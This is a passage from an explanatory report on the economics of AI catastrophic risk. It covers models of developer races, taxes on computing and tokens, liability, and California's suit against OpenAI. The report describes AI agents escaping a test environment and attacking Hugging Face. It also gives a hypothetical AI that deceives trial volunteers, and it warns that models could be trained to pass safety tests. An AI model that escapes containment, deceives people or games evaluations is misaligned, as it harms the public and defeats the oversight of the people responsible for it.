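Jones's model has a single representative person, who both pays for safety and benefits from it. It has no developers, so it cannot show whether the money should come from them, their customers or taxpayers. Jones believes that AI companies impose huge costs on others, and he told Gilson that each company has reason to keep racing as long as the others do. He ends the paper by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that train and run most advanced AI, and spend the revenue on safety research.

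Gan's model gives a partial answer for where one company should find computing for safety research. Taking it from research on stronger models delays better products, while taking it from customers reduces their services immediately. Which loss is smaller depends on how much of the capability research's computing customers could use once that research was finished. In the baseline, the computing for safety should come from customers alone if they could use more than 63.5% of what was freed, and partly from capability research if they could use less. The baseline also assumes that capability research starts with half of the computing. If it started with more than 64%, taking computing from that research would cause the smaller loss even if customers could use everything it freed.

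A GPU tax would raise money from the companies that create the risk, but it would charge the same for a chip used to search for new drugs as for one used to train a dangerous model. Like the tax on coal that gives no reward for burning it cleanly, it would not reward safer use. The revenue also need not match the research budget. A correct tax on a single one-in-a-million risk would raise $3.4 billion, nearly twice what the thirteen funders expect to give in 2026. If researchers could use only half of that well, the government should keep the tax unchanged and spend the rest on something else.

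## Models of competing AI developers under taxes and subsidies

A tax on computing power would raise money for safety research, and it would also change how AI developers compete. A developer in a race may respond to a tax or a subsidy differently from a factory in the coal town. A factory that cleans up its smoke loses some profit, but a developer that moves computing power from performance to safety also makes a rival more likely to win. Economists who model these races often use the term "safety tax" for the performance a developer gives up by spending on safety. The term describes a safety-performance trade-off, not a tax that a government collects.

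### How developers divide their computing

In the model of Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, each developer buys computing at a price *r* and uses some of it to improve performance, *p*, and the rest to improve safety, *s*:

*p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^*β*

*s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^*α* × *p*^(−*θ*)

*X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the amounts of computing used for performance and for safety. *B* and *A* measure how productive the developer is at each, and *β* and *α* measure how quickly performance and safety grow with more computing. The trade-off between the two depends on *θ*. When *θ* is high, a better-performing system is much harder to make safe. When *θ* is zero or negative, better performance does not make a system harder to make safe, as with self-driving cars if customers refuse to buy unsafe ones.

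A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so one with a performance of 3 beats a rival with a performance of 1 three times out of four. Safety, *s*, is the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster, so a developer with an *s* of 4 has a one in five chance of causing one. In the main version of the model, a developer can cause a disaster whether or not it wins. If a disaster happens, the winner gets no prize and every developer loses an amount *d*. Developers do not take harm to the public into account in their decisions.

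Jensen and colleagues could not solve the model with algebra, so they computed the outcome for many combinations of values. In each outcome, no developer could do better by changing its own spending. They describe their conclusions as robust observations about the model, not as mathematical proofs.

### Dearer computing

If the developers are identical, a higher price for computing makes disaster less likely only when *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. If a developer multiplies both uses of computing by *c*, its safety changes by a factor of *c*^(*α* − *θβ*). When *θβ* is larger than *α*, the extra performance reduces safety more than the extra safety work increases it, so everyone is safer with less computing.

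For example, let *α* and *β* both be 0.5, so that four times the computing gives twice the performance. The critical value of *θ* is then 1. Solving the equations for two developers with *A* = 10, *B* = 1 and *d* = 1 gives these results:

| *θ* | Chance of disaster when computing costs 1 | Chance of disaster when computing costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26.9% | 29.3% |
| 1.5 | 10.9% | 10.1% |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because the difference between the rows depends on the units chosen for performance. Doubling the price raises the risk in one case and lowers it in the other, and neither change is large. In a summary of the work, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen similarly did not think that changing prices alone was an especially promising way to improve safety. He expected discounts for developers that pass a safety audit to work much better.

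The rule also assumes that safety and performance each follow a power law, the kind of formula shown above. Experiments support this for performance, but Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that there is far less research on how safety grows with computing. Nobody has measured *θ* for advanced AI, so a government cannot use the model to predict whether a tax on computing would make a disaster more or less likely.

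### A subsidy for one developer

A government could instead subsidize computing for a single developer. Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough subsidy can make disaster as unlikely as the government wants. The rivals fall so far behind that the favoured developer no longer needs to worry about losing, and it uses its cheap computing for safety.

The subsidy may have to be enormous. In the example with *θ* = 1.5, halving the price for one developer raises the chance of disaster from 10.9% to 11.1%. Cutting its price to a thousandth of the rival's lowers the chance only to about 6%. A small advantage raises the risk because the rival still has a reason to catch up by neglecting safety, while the favoured developer spends part of the subsidy on performance. The result also assumes that the prize has a fixed value. If a more capable system is worth more, even a developer with no rivals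 may keep improving performance at the expense of safety.

When a government can afford only a modest subsidy, it matters which developer receives it. Jensen and colleagues compared two developers, one of which got twice as much performance from the same computing, and offered half-price computing to one or both. With a moderately strong trade-off, subsidising the more productive developer worked best, because a bigger lead relieved the pressure on it. With a still stronger trade-off, it was best to offer no subsidy. With a weak trade-off, helping the leader could be worse than helping the laggard, because the laggard would cut corners to keep up if it got no help.

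It seems obvious that a government should favour the more cautious developer, but this can backfire. Jensen's *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors* considers two developers that differ only in how much a disaster would cost them, with *α*, *β* and *θ* all equal to 0.5. He found that if one of them has to pay more for computing, it should be the cautious one. The size of the effect can be calculated by keeping the other values from the earlier example and letting a disaster cost the cautious developer 2 and the other 1:

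| Who gets half-price computing | Less cautious developer causes a disaster | More cautious developer causes a disaster | Chance of any disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14.3% | 11.8% | 24.4% |
| Less cautious developer | 12.5% | 11.8% | 22.8% |
| More cautious developer | 14.6% | 10.6% | 23.6% |

When the cautious developer gets the subsidy, its rival takes more risks to stay competitive, but the cautious developer hardly changes its behaviour when the subsidy goes to its rival. Here both subsidies reduce the risk, and subsidising the less cautious developer reduces it by twice as much. When Jensen raised *θ* to 1.5, cheaper computing for either developer made disaster more likely, and giving it to the cautious one was still the worse choice.

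This advice depends heavily on how the model defines caution and who can cause a disaster. Suppose instead that only the winner can cause one, and that the developers differ in how hard they think safety is to achieve. If one thinks it is trivially easy, the government should subsidise the other. If they disagree only a little, subsidising the more worried developer can again be the worse choice. A government that does not know which of these descriptions fits has no good basis for choosing which developer to subsidise.

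### The number of firms

Developers in Jensen's model can buy as much computing as they like at the market price. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes instead that each firm has a fixed stock of resources to divide between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Resources put into speed improve a firm's chance of building AGI first, while those put into safety lower the chance of catastrophe but delay AGI's arrival.

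If the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm has more rivals to beat, so a larger share goes into speed and AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off.

A simple example shows how that can be rational. Suppose that AGI is worth £100 billion to the winner if it is safe, that it has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a catastrophe would cost every firm £500 billion. The winner's expected gain from the prize is £80 billion and its expected loss from a catastrophe is £100 billion, so it expects to lose £20 billion overall. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But each firm stays in the race because, if it drops out while a rival carries on, it still expects to lose £100 billion and has no chance of the prize.

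More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the danger reverses at the critical number of firms. According to a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the economists work, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each then has enough to work on safety as well as capability. A tax or limit on computing could therefore make a market with few firms more dangerous and a crowded one safer.

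Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. In the model, a public project that puts safety before speed also helps, because it offers a safer route to AGI and encourages private firms to be more careful. The project has to be cautious, because an ordinary extra competitor would make the race worse. A merger policy has drawbacks that the model omits, such as higher prices for customers.

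Other models disagree about whether more firms mean more risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) puts the chance of catastrophe at 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. But in an earlier model by Polborn (2025), one of the three economists who wrote the AGI paper, additional players make everyone less reckless, and the main danger comes from having at least two. Tsoy's more favourable result for competition is about competition among businesses that buy AI models, not among developers. These disagreements are a reason not to base merger policy on any one model.

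### Charging developers for the risk

A Pigouvian tax normally equals the harm done to others, because the person causing the harm already takes account of any harm to himself. In a race, a tax of that size may be too small. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two states that each decide when to deploy AGI. Suppose again that there is a 20% chance of catastrophe, that a catastrophe would cost each state £500 billion, and that deploying AGI costs £20 billion. If the system is safe, the state that deploys first receives the whole benefit and its rival receives nothing. If it is unsafe, both states suffer equally.

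Each state expects to lose £100 billion from a catastrophe whether it leads or follows, so the loss does not affect its decision. Each will try to go first once AGI is worth more than £25 billion, because an 80% chance of £25 billion just covers the cost of deployment. For the two states together, deployment is worthwhile only if AGI is worth more than £275 billion. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, this joint threshold would rise to about £2.5 trillion, but each state would still race once AGI was worth more than £25 billion.

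To correct this, a state that deploys an unsafe system must owe £1 trillion, the loss to both states, and not just the £500 billion its rival loses. This is because the state also ignores its own loss, which it expects to suffer whoever deploys first. Tan acknowledges that no company or state could put up security worth twice the cost of global ruin. But even a liability of £100 billion would help, by raising the threshold at which the states race from £25 billion to £50 billion.

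Another remedy in the model is to guarantee the state that comes second a share of the benefits. If that share were about 45%, neither state would deploy before AGI was worth £275 billion. No government has authority over both states, so neither policy is a tax in the usual sense, and both would need a treaty. Tan's practical proposal also differs from the formula, in which a state pays only if its system turns out to be unsafe. Under the proposal, a state would lose its deposit for deploying a system without a safety certificate, whatever happened afterwards.

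Tan's conclusion that a worse catastrophe does not slow the race depends on the assumption that waiting achieves nothing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each see whether the other has stopped. When the risk is high, each prefers to stop as long as its rival does too. Both stop at some finite level of technology if each sees immediately that the other has stopped, but they may race until disaster strikes if they find out too slowly. A charge on risk might therefore achieve more if inspectors could quickly confirm that a rival had stopped, though the model does not include such a charge.

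Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much a charge could achieve. Three labs race from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses the best human experts. Each chooses how much of its computing to use for capability research and devotes a fixed 5% to safety. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the business of all three, but each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, because the rest of the loss falls on the other two. Gan also worked out what would happen if each lab counted the whole danger. A charge for the loss to the other labs would have the same effect, though Gan does not call this a tax.

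| | Chance of catastrophe if the race starts at 75% | Chance of catastrophe if the race starts at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Race with no policy | 75% | 25% |
| Each lab counts the full danger of its own research | 33% | About 8% |
| One rule sets the same research share for all labs | 6% | 4% |

The charge removes most of the risk in both cases, but less than the common rule does. Under the charge, each lab still gains customers by arriving before the others, while the common rule makes them all arrive together. In the high-risk case, the common rule cuts capability research from 50% of computing to 0.06% and stretches an 18-month period to 69 months.

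A full Pigouvian tax would have to be larger than the charge in the table, because Gan counts only the labs' own losses, not the public's. The figures also depend on how much labs are assumed to gain from arriving early. Gan chose the value that makes racing labs spend half their computing on capability research, rather than estimating it from data. If the period lasts less than about 13 months, no value produces that result.

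Liability may also need to be lower than the full harm when customers receive benefits they do not pay for. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that a single firm releases its system at the right time if its share of the harm it pays for equals its share of the total benefit. Suppose a system earns the firm £20 million, gives customers another £60 million of benefit, and might do £100 million of harm. The firm receives a quarter of the benefit, so it should pay for a quarter of the harm, or £25 million. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would sometimes hold back a system worth releasing.

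With two firms, the same liability rule can align their joint interest with society's, yet each may still release too early to gain a lead in the market. Choi and colleagues also found that if the firms' systems are similar and private testing reveals little, each may instead release too late, waiting for the other to go first so it can learn from the other's mistakes. A tax designed only to slow the race would make that delay worse.

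Jensen and colleagues also describe a 2021 model by Han and colleagues that directly compares taxes on unsafe development with subsidies for safe development. Both reduced risk under some conditions, but only the taxes could also prevent useful innovation. This fits the example from Choi and colleagues, in which a tax equal to the full harm is too high.

### Cheaper safety research

Better safety methods let a developer achieve the same safety with less computing, and a developer in a race may use part of the freed computing to improve performance. In the example with *θ* = 0.5, suppose publicly funded research gives both developers a method that doubles their productivity at safety work. If they kept using the same amounts of computing for safety and performance, the chance of disaster would fall from 27% to 15%. Instead, they cut computing for safety by about a quarter and increase computing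 for performance by about 40%, so the chance falls only to 18% and more than a quarter of the gain is lost.

Gan found a response of similar size in a very different model. When safety research becomes 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same speed, but they speed up and it falls only to 66%. Over a range of larger improvements, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the gain. Better safety research still makes the race considerably safer in both models, but a funder who ignored the labs' response would overestimate what the money achieves.

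Requiring labs to use more computing for safety has a similar effect. If every lab in Gan's model must use 25% of its computing for safety instead of 5%, the labs take computing from customers and use everything that remains for capability research. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54%. If the labs also faced a common limit on capability research, it would be 4%.

In another model, safety research can help end the race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes two firms whose technology is safe until it gets ahead of a safety threshold, which advances at a fixed rate. The firms can race at full speed or keep pace with the threshold. Keeping pace gives up some profit growth, while racing risks a disaster that ends profits.

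Suppose profits would grow by 10% a year if both firms raced. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed, slowing to match it lowers their growth by 5 percentage points a year, so they are jointly better off slowing down when racing carries an annual risk of disaster above 5%. If research raises the speed of safety to 90% of the top speed, they lose only 1 point of growth and are better off slowing down when the risk is above 1%. But each firm also wants to take business from the other, so they may still race when both would gain by slowing down, even if safety advances almost as fast as the technology. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find restraint easier to sustain if they took account of society's losses, as a charge on risk would make them do.

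Spillovers from capability research could also help. Gan considers an ideal case in which every lab immediately publishes all its capability findings. No lab can then get ahead, so they all slow to the pace set by the common rule. Spillovers would discourage a dangerous race in this case, just as they discourage useful research in most industries. In practice, labs publish late and leave out some results, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

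### Shared research, states and data

None of these models fully captures the reason for subsidising safety research, which is that one developer's findings can make other developers' systems safer. In Jensen's model, a developer's safety spending protects only its own system. Tan and Fudenberg and Koh let safety improve at a rate that nobody chooses, and Gan fixes each lab's share of safety spending. The example in which both developers receive a free method shows how they might respond to public research, but not how much they would have discovered and shared without it.

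A race could make a developer more or less willing to share safety methods. Publishing a method lets a rival shift computing power toward performance, which is a reason to keep the method secret. Publishing also makes the rival less likely to cause a disaster that would harm the developer that published it. A model that included both effects could estimate how large a research subsidy should be, as Fischer and Newell did for renewable energy.

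Most of the models also assume that one authority can apply the same policy to every competitor. If only one country taxes risk, its developers may slow down while foreign ones continue. In Gan's model, when one of three labs cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two slow down only partly, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. It falls to 6% when all three follow the rule. But those labs share a market, and states may respond differently because they also care about military power.

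No one has yet tested these models on the behaviour of real developers. Gan takes the 75% risk and the 18-month race from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Jensen and colleagues chose their parameter values to explore the model. Economists could begin by comparing how developers with different computing costs divide their computing power between performance and safety, much as Aghion and colleagues compared carmakers facing different fuel prices. Companies would have to report their safety spending consistently, and the comparison would still not show how much each unit of spending reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

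## Proposals to tax AI or make developers pay for harm

No government yet charges AI developers for the risk of a catastrophe, and the AI taxes before American lawmakers are designed for other purposes. Most would raise money, protect jobs, or make data centres pay for the strain they put on local power and water supplies. Lawsuits are closer to the charges in the economic models, because the amount a developer pays can depend on the harm it does. California sued OpenAI in November 2026.

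### Taxes for revenue and jobs

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options for American local, state and federal governments. Ten apply to data centres, two to chips, three to data, ten to AI companies and their products, and four to employers that automate work. The other five are general reforms, such as a wealth tax. Ramzanali wants taxes to make AI companies pay their fair share, discourage layoffs and speculative investment, and limit the power of large firms. A few options, including charges on data centres' emissions and water use, resemble Pigou's tax, but none of the 34 headings mentions the danger of an AI system.

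Governments could start by ending the tax breaks they already give. Many American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. Where the sales tax is 6%, ending the exemption would raise a developer's costs as much as a new 6% tax on that equipment.

A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), would tax the use of AI more broadly. Three Democrats introduced it in the House of Representatives on 6 August. The House referred it to two committees, and neither appears to have acted on it. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens, the small units of text that models read and write, or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more. The token charge would therefore apply only to a company whose tokens were worth more than 1.5 times its AI revenue. The money would fund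 jobs in fields such as construction and child care.

These rates apply while unemployment is 5% or less, and they increase as unemployment rises above that. This suits a jobs programme, which needs more money when more people are out of work. It would make little sense for a charge on danger, because the tax would rise in a recession unrelated to AI but not when a developer released a model ten times as dangerous as its last.

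The tax is small even as a jobs policy. Rep. Greg Casar's office says in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) that it would help cancel out the tax break companies get when they automate a job. An American worker earning $60,000 and their employer together pay about $9,200 a year in payroll taxes. If the employer replaced that worker with $20,000 of AI services, the 3% tax would raise $600.

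For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the bill instead taxes the company that uses the model, and only if it uses the model to cut workforce costs. A developer could publish a dangerous model, which it could never recall, and owe nothing for publishing it.

Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would impose a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and give shares in the companies to the public. According to Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Sanders would distribute the proceeds directly to Americans or leave their use to Congress. A one-time tax does not make a company's next risky release more expensive. Public shareholders might vote for more caution, but they would also profit if the companies grew quickly.

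Other proposals focus on data centres. Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren have each proposed taxes aimed partly at them, with money for workers. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. A tax on electricity use can track a real harm fairly closely, because new data centres can raise their neighbours' electricity bills and utilities already meter the power.

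In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Juliette Faivre and Sarah Cen count catastrophic risk among the harms that developers leave out of their decisions. For the risks of large models, they suggest a tax on unusually high profits, though they acknowledge that it would not put a price on any particular harm. The tax would also currently miss some of the most important developers, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable, as Ramzanali notes.

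The proposed taxes can still be worth having as a way to pursue a fairer distribution of income or a public stake in AI companies, which the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP) counts as separate aims from correcting specific harms. But it would be a mistake to count a tax adopted for those aims as a safety policy.

### Equal computing power, unequal care

More computing power usually produces a more capable model, and more capable models can do more damage, so a tax on computing is partly tied to danger. But a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one that used the same amount of computing.

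Suppose two developers each spend $100 million on computing. The first also spends $20 million on specialists who find and fix dangerous behaviour, which leaves $10 million of expected harm to other people. The second hires none and leaves $90 million of expected harm. A 50% tax on computing and a tax equal to the expected harm would each raise $100 million from the two developers combined, but the second developer would have lower total costs than the first under the computing tax and higher total costs under the harm tax.

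| Developer's total cost | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | $120 million | $100 million |
| 50% tax on computing | $170 million | $150 million |
| Tax equal to expected harm | $130 million | $190 million |

Hiring the specialists would cost the careless developer $20 million and save it $80 million under the tax on harm, but the developer would gain nothing from hiring them under the computing tax. The computing tax can also discourage care, because some safety work needs extra computing. OpenAI's monitoring needed 20% more computing, which would cost $20 million on a $100 million budget, and a 50% tax would add another $10 million.

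More efficient training weakens the tax further. Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* points out that these efficiency gains shrink the base of a computing tax, meaning the amount taxed. A developer that learned to train the same model with half the computing would pay half the tax, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

Tokens are an even worse measure. If a million tokens sell for $10, a 2,000-token answer that helps someone make a biological weapon sells for two cents, and a 2% tax on it would be 0.04 cents. The tax on a million harmless school essays of the same length would total $400.

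A tax on tokens sold also misses anything that goes wrong before a sale. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models in a test attacked another company, and OpenAI had no sales from those models to tax. *Future tax policy*, an article by the economist Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, recommends distinguishing final AI services from investment in productive capital. A government that wants revenue has good reason to tax what consumers buy and leave investment alone, but some of the danger comes from the investment, which such a tax would miss.

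The main proposals differ in which harms they follow:

| Tax on | Harm or problem it follows best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Demand for electricity | How carefully the developer works |
| Tokens or AI revenue | Replacement of workers, roughly | Training and internal testing |
| Data centres' power and water | Higher bills and shortages nearby | What the computers are doing |
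| Unusually high profits | Concentration of wealth | Developers that make a loss |

Tokens are also hard to define. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* quotes a sceptic who doubts that anyone can say what one token is. Casar replies in The American Prospect that AI companies already count tokens to bill their largest customers. That is a fair answer for a tax on the value of tokens, as in the House bill, but a fixed charge per token would be easier to avoid because a developer could redesign its system to fit more text into each token.

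Faivre and Cen discuss exempting systems that do well in safety tests from a broad tax, so that the tax depends on how careful developers are. Suppose the 50% computing tax did not apply to models that behaved dangerously in fewer than 1% of test cases. A developer whose model did so in 1.1% of cases could save $50 million with a slight improvement, but one at 20% might give up, and one at 0.9% would have no reason to improve. A tax rate that fell steadily as test results improved would avoid the sudden jump. Developers could still train their models to pass the tests without making them safer, and Faivre and Cen warn that regulators would have to watch for this and keep the tests up to date.

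### Punitive damages for the harm that did not happen

Liability works like a tax on harm, but it is imposed after the harm occurs. A court can examine what went wrong, so it does not need to use computing or tokens as a proxy for danger. But it cannot collect damages for a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or leaves nobody to sue.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages, meaning money beyond compensation, when an AI system does limited harm in a way that shows it could have done something far worse. The extra damages would stand in for the "uninsurable" harm that no court could make the developer pay for. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would allow them without either. He would also hold developers liable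 even if they had taken reasonable care, and require them to carry insurance.

His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or pressures people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. Their medical costs might be modest, but the incident shows that the developer released a system that would deceive people to reach its goal, without knowing how far it would go.

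The size of the award depends on how likely the smaller accident was. Suppose a flaw adds the earlier one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone in the United States, an expected harm of $3.4 billion. If the same flaw has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident that people survive, the court should add $34 billion to the ordinary compensation. The developer would then pay an extra $3.4 billion on average, the same as under a correct tax. If the smaller accident had only a 1% chance, the award would have to be $340 billion, which probably no developer could pay.

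This works only if preventing the small accident also prevents the large one. Suppose the developer hides the flaw, so that the chance of a small accident falls from 10% to 1% while the chance of catastrophe stays the same. If each small accident costs the developer $34 billion, its expected payment falls by 90%, although the public is no safer from catastrophe. Weil therefore wants the largest awards where the precautions that would have prevented the small harm would also have done most to prevent the large one. Developers would still pay nothing for the risk of a catastrophe that no smaller accident precedes.

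American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would rarely be acceptable, and in 2007 that a jury may not punish a defendant for harm to people outside the case. If the patients in the drug trial lost $10 million, an extra $34 billion would be 3,400 times their compensation, mostly for harm that nobody suffered. A law that set out the formula in advance would give developers fair warning, but courts might still reject the awards.

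Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in 2024 that liability should complement the regulation of advanced AI but cannot replace it. Under Weil's proposal, a judge or jury would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that did not happen, which is much of the problem a tax authority would face. They would have better evidence than an official who sets a tax in advance, including the accident itself and the developer's internal records. But very large awards would give developers a reason to hide smaller accidents, which are the best warning the public has.

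### California's case against OpenAI

The July attack shows that ordinary compensation may reflect little of the wider danger. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of OpenAI's agents left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The state alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from the models for testing and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and it calls the attack entirely foreseeable. If repairs cost Hugging Face $5 million, full compensation would be $5 million, whatever the attack revealed about the chance of something worse.

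In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), a press release about California's suit against OpenAI, the state's Attorney General objects that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's experiments. Pigou made the same objection to smoke, but the state is not asking for a charge equal to the harm. Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that the state wants monetary damages, but the complaint's title does not mention them. It lists an end to the nuisance, a court order, civil penalties and other remedies of that kind. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the risky practices, Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

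Charging a developer for harm can deter it when taking away its profits would not. Suppose a developer saves $1 million by skipping a precaution and exposes the public to $50 million of expected harm. If the state always found out and took the $1 million, the developer would gain nothing by skipping the precaution. If the state found out only half the time, the developer would still come out $500,000 ahead on average. A charge of $50 million would deter the developer even if the state caught only one case in ten.

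The court order may matter more than the money, because it could require OpenAI to change how it tests its models. To write a good order, a judge needs to know which precautions work, as a regulator does when it sets safety rules.

OpenAI's spokesman told Boone that the suit appears to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards. His first point has some economic merit, since an order that binds one developer may send customers to its rivals. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), written for four campaign groups, instead names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together. An order against all five would come closer to the common rule that worked best in Gan's model of the race,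 although it would not cover foreign developers.

Florida's suit against OpenAI is more like an ex-post tax. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the state alleges negligence, among other things, and seeks damages as well as penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. A fixed penalty of that kind does not vary with the harm, whether someone loses $50 or dies.

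### Moving abroad and falling behind

The most common objection to a tax on computing is leakage, the movement of computing abroad to avoid the tax. Ostertag (2026), in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, argued that such a tax would slow productivity growth and drive investment abroad while doing little for workers. Whether developers leave depends on the tax rate. If computing that costs $100 million at home would cost $115 million abroad, a developer would save money by moving under a 50% tax but not under a 10% tax.

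How much damage leakage does depends on whether the harm is local. When a data centre that strains a town's water supply moves away, the strain on that town ends, though another town may now have the problem. When a developer moves a dangerous training run abroad, the first country loses the tax revenue but still faces the risk, because a catastrophe would cross borders.

Faivre and Cen note that governments could reduce leakage by adopting similar taxes together, or by taxing consumption, which is harder to move. A tax on AI services sold to Americans would apply wherever the company trained its models. This approach deals with leakage well when the tax is meant to raise revenue, but only partly when it is meant to reduce catastrophic risk, since a developer could still train a dangerous model abroad and use it there without selling anything in the United States.

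A tax could also slow the developers that stay. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* warns of weaker American competitiveness. A rough calculation suggests a small tax would have little effect. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year. If a developer's computing grows at that rate and its budget is fixed, a 10% tax sets it back about 25 days, and a 50% tax about three and a half months.

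That is reassuring about the taxes before Congress, but it also means they would do little to slow a dangerous race. A correct charge for catastrophic risk could be as large as a developer's whole budget. If one country imposed it alone, its developers might drop out while foreign ones carried on. The objection about rivals is therefore strongest against the tax that would reduce the danger most, and only an agreement between countries would fully answer it.

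The Tax Policy Center argues more generally that the goals of slowing AI and raising revenue conflict. In the coal town, the two goals conflicted only at tax rates above £50 a ton. The correct tax of £40 raised £2,400, and a tax of £50 would have raised slightly more while cutting coal use further. Revenue would have fallen at higher rates, to just £900 at £90 a ton. A modest AI tax could likewise slow AI somewhat and raise some revenue, but a tax high enough to stop a dangerous activity would raise nothing from it.

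### Who pays, and whether Congress would agree

Developers may pass a tax on to their customers. This is partly how a corrective tax works, because higher prices discourage use. In the earlier example, the careless developer would have to recover $60 million more than the careful one under a tax equal to the expected harm, and would probably lose customers. A tax on computing would raise both developers' costs by $50 million and give customers no new reason to prefer the careful one. Higher prices could be unfair to poorer users and small businesses, but the government could use some of the revenue to compensate them.

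AI companies also have more money and expertise for lobbying than the people a tax would protect. Faivre and Cen warn that the companies may win narrow definitions and exemptions that leave the tax with little effect, and cite evidence that companies that lobby pay lower effective tax rates. Public opinion offsets some of this advantage. Ramzanali cites a poll in which 64% of voters in closely contested states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies, though a campaign organisation published the poll and respondents did not have to choose between particular taxes. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) attributes the plans to progressives, which suggests that the plans would struggle in a divided Congress.

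A tax has a procedural advantage because Congress can pass major tax laws by a simple majority through a process called budget reconciliation. Most other bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome opponents' delaying tactics. Reconciliation excludes provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to another purpose. A tax that raises money for jobs should therefore qualify easily, but a charge designed to stop dangerous training and expected to raise little revenue might not.

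### Spending the revenue on safety research

It seems fair to spend the revenue from a tax on AI risk on research that reduces the risk. But the right research budget may be larger or smaller than that revenue, because it depends on what research can achieve, while the right tax depends on the harm.

Suppose an AI system is worth $60 million to its developer and would do $100 million of expected harm. A correct tax of $100 million would stop the release and so raise nothing. Research costing $15 million could cut the expected harm to $20 million, which would make the system worth releasing and leave society $25 million better off. If the tax were the only source of funding for safety research, there would be no money for it when it was most useful. In other cases, the tax can raise more than researchers could use well, as the $3.4 billion charge on a one-in-a-million risk might.

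A tax on use also brings in money only after a dangerous system is in use, but research has to start before then. Reserving the revenue for research, known as earmarking, would make the research agency's budget depend on the activity it was supposed to make safer. If a slower and safer industry used less computing, an agency funded by a tax on computing would lose money.

Faivre and Cen still see a case for earmarking, because without it a legislature may spend the revenue on something unrelated. A dedicated tax can also provide steadier funding than a budget that Congress reconsiders every year. Fees from tobacco companies already help pay for US tobacco regulation, and California has spent part of a tobacco tax on teaching schoolchildren not to smoke. Voters may accept a new tax more readily if they know what it will pay for. The sponsors of the House bill seem to expect this, though they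 would spend the money on jobs.

A legislature could get much of this benefit by guaranteeing safety research a minimum sum each year from the tax and covering any shortfall from general funds. The research agency could ask for more when it had good projects, and any remaining tax revenue would go to the treasury. The legislature could then set the tax rate according to the harm without making the research budget depend on the revenue.

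## Proposals and programmes that pay for AI safety research

A government that funds AI safety research must decide who chooses the projects. The most detailed American proposals would use tax credits, which let developers choose, while Britain mostly gives grants.

### A tax credit for developers

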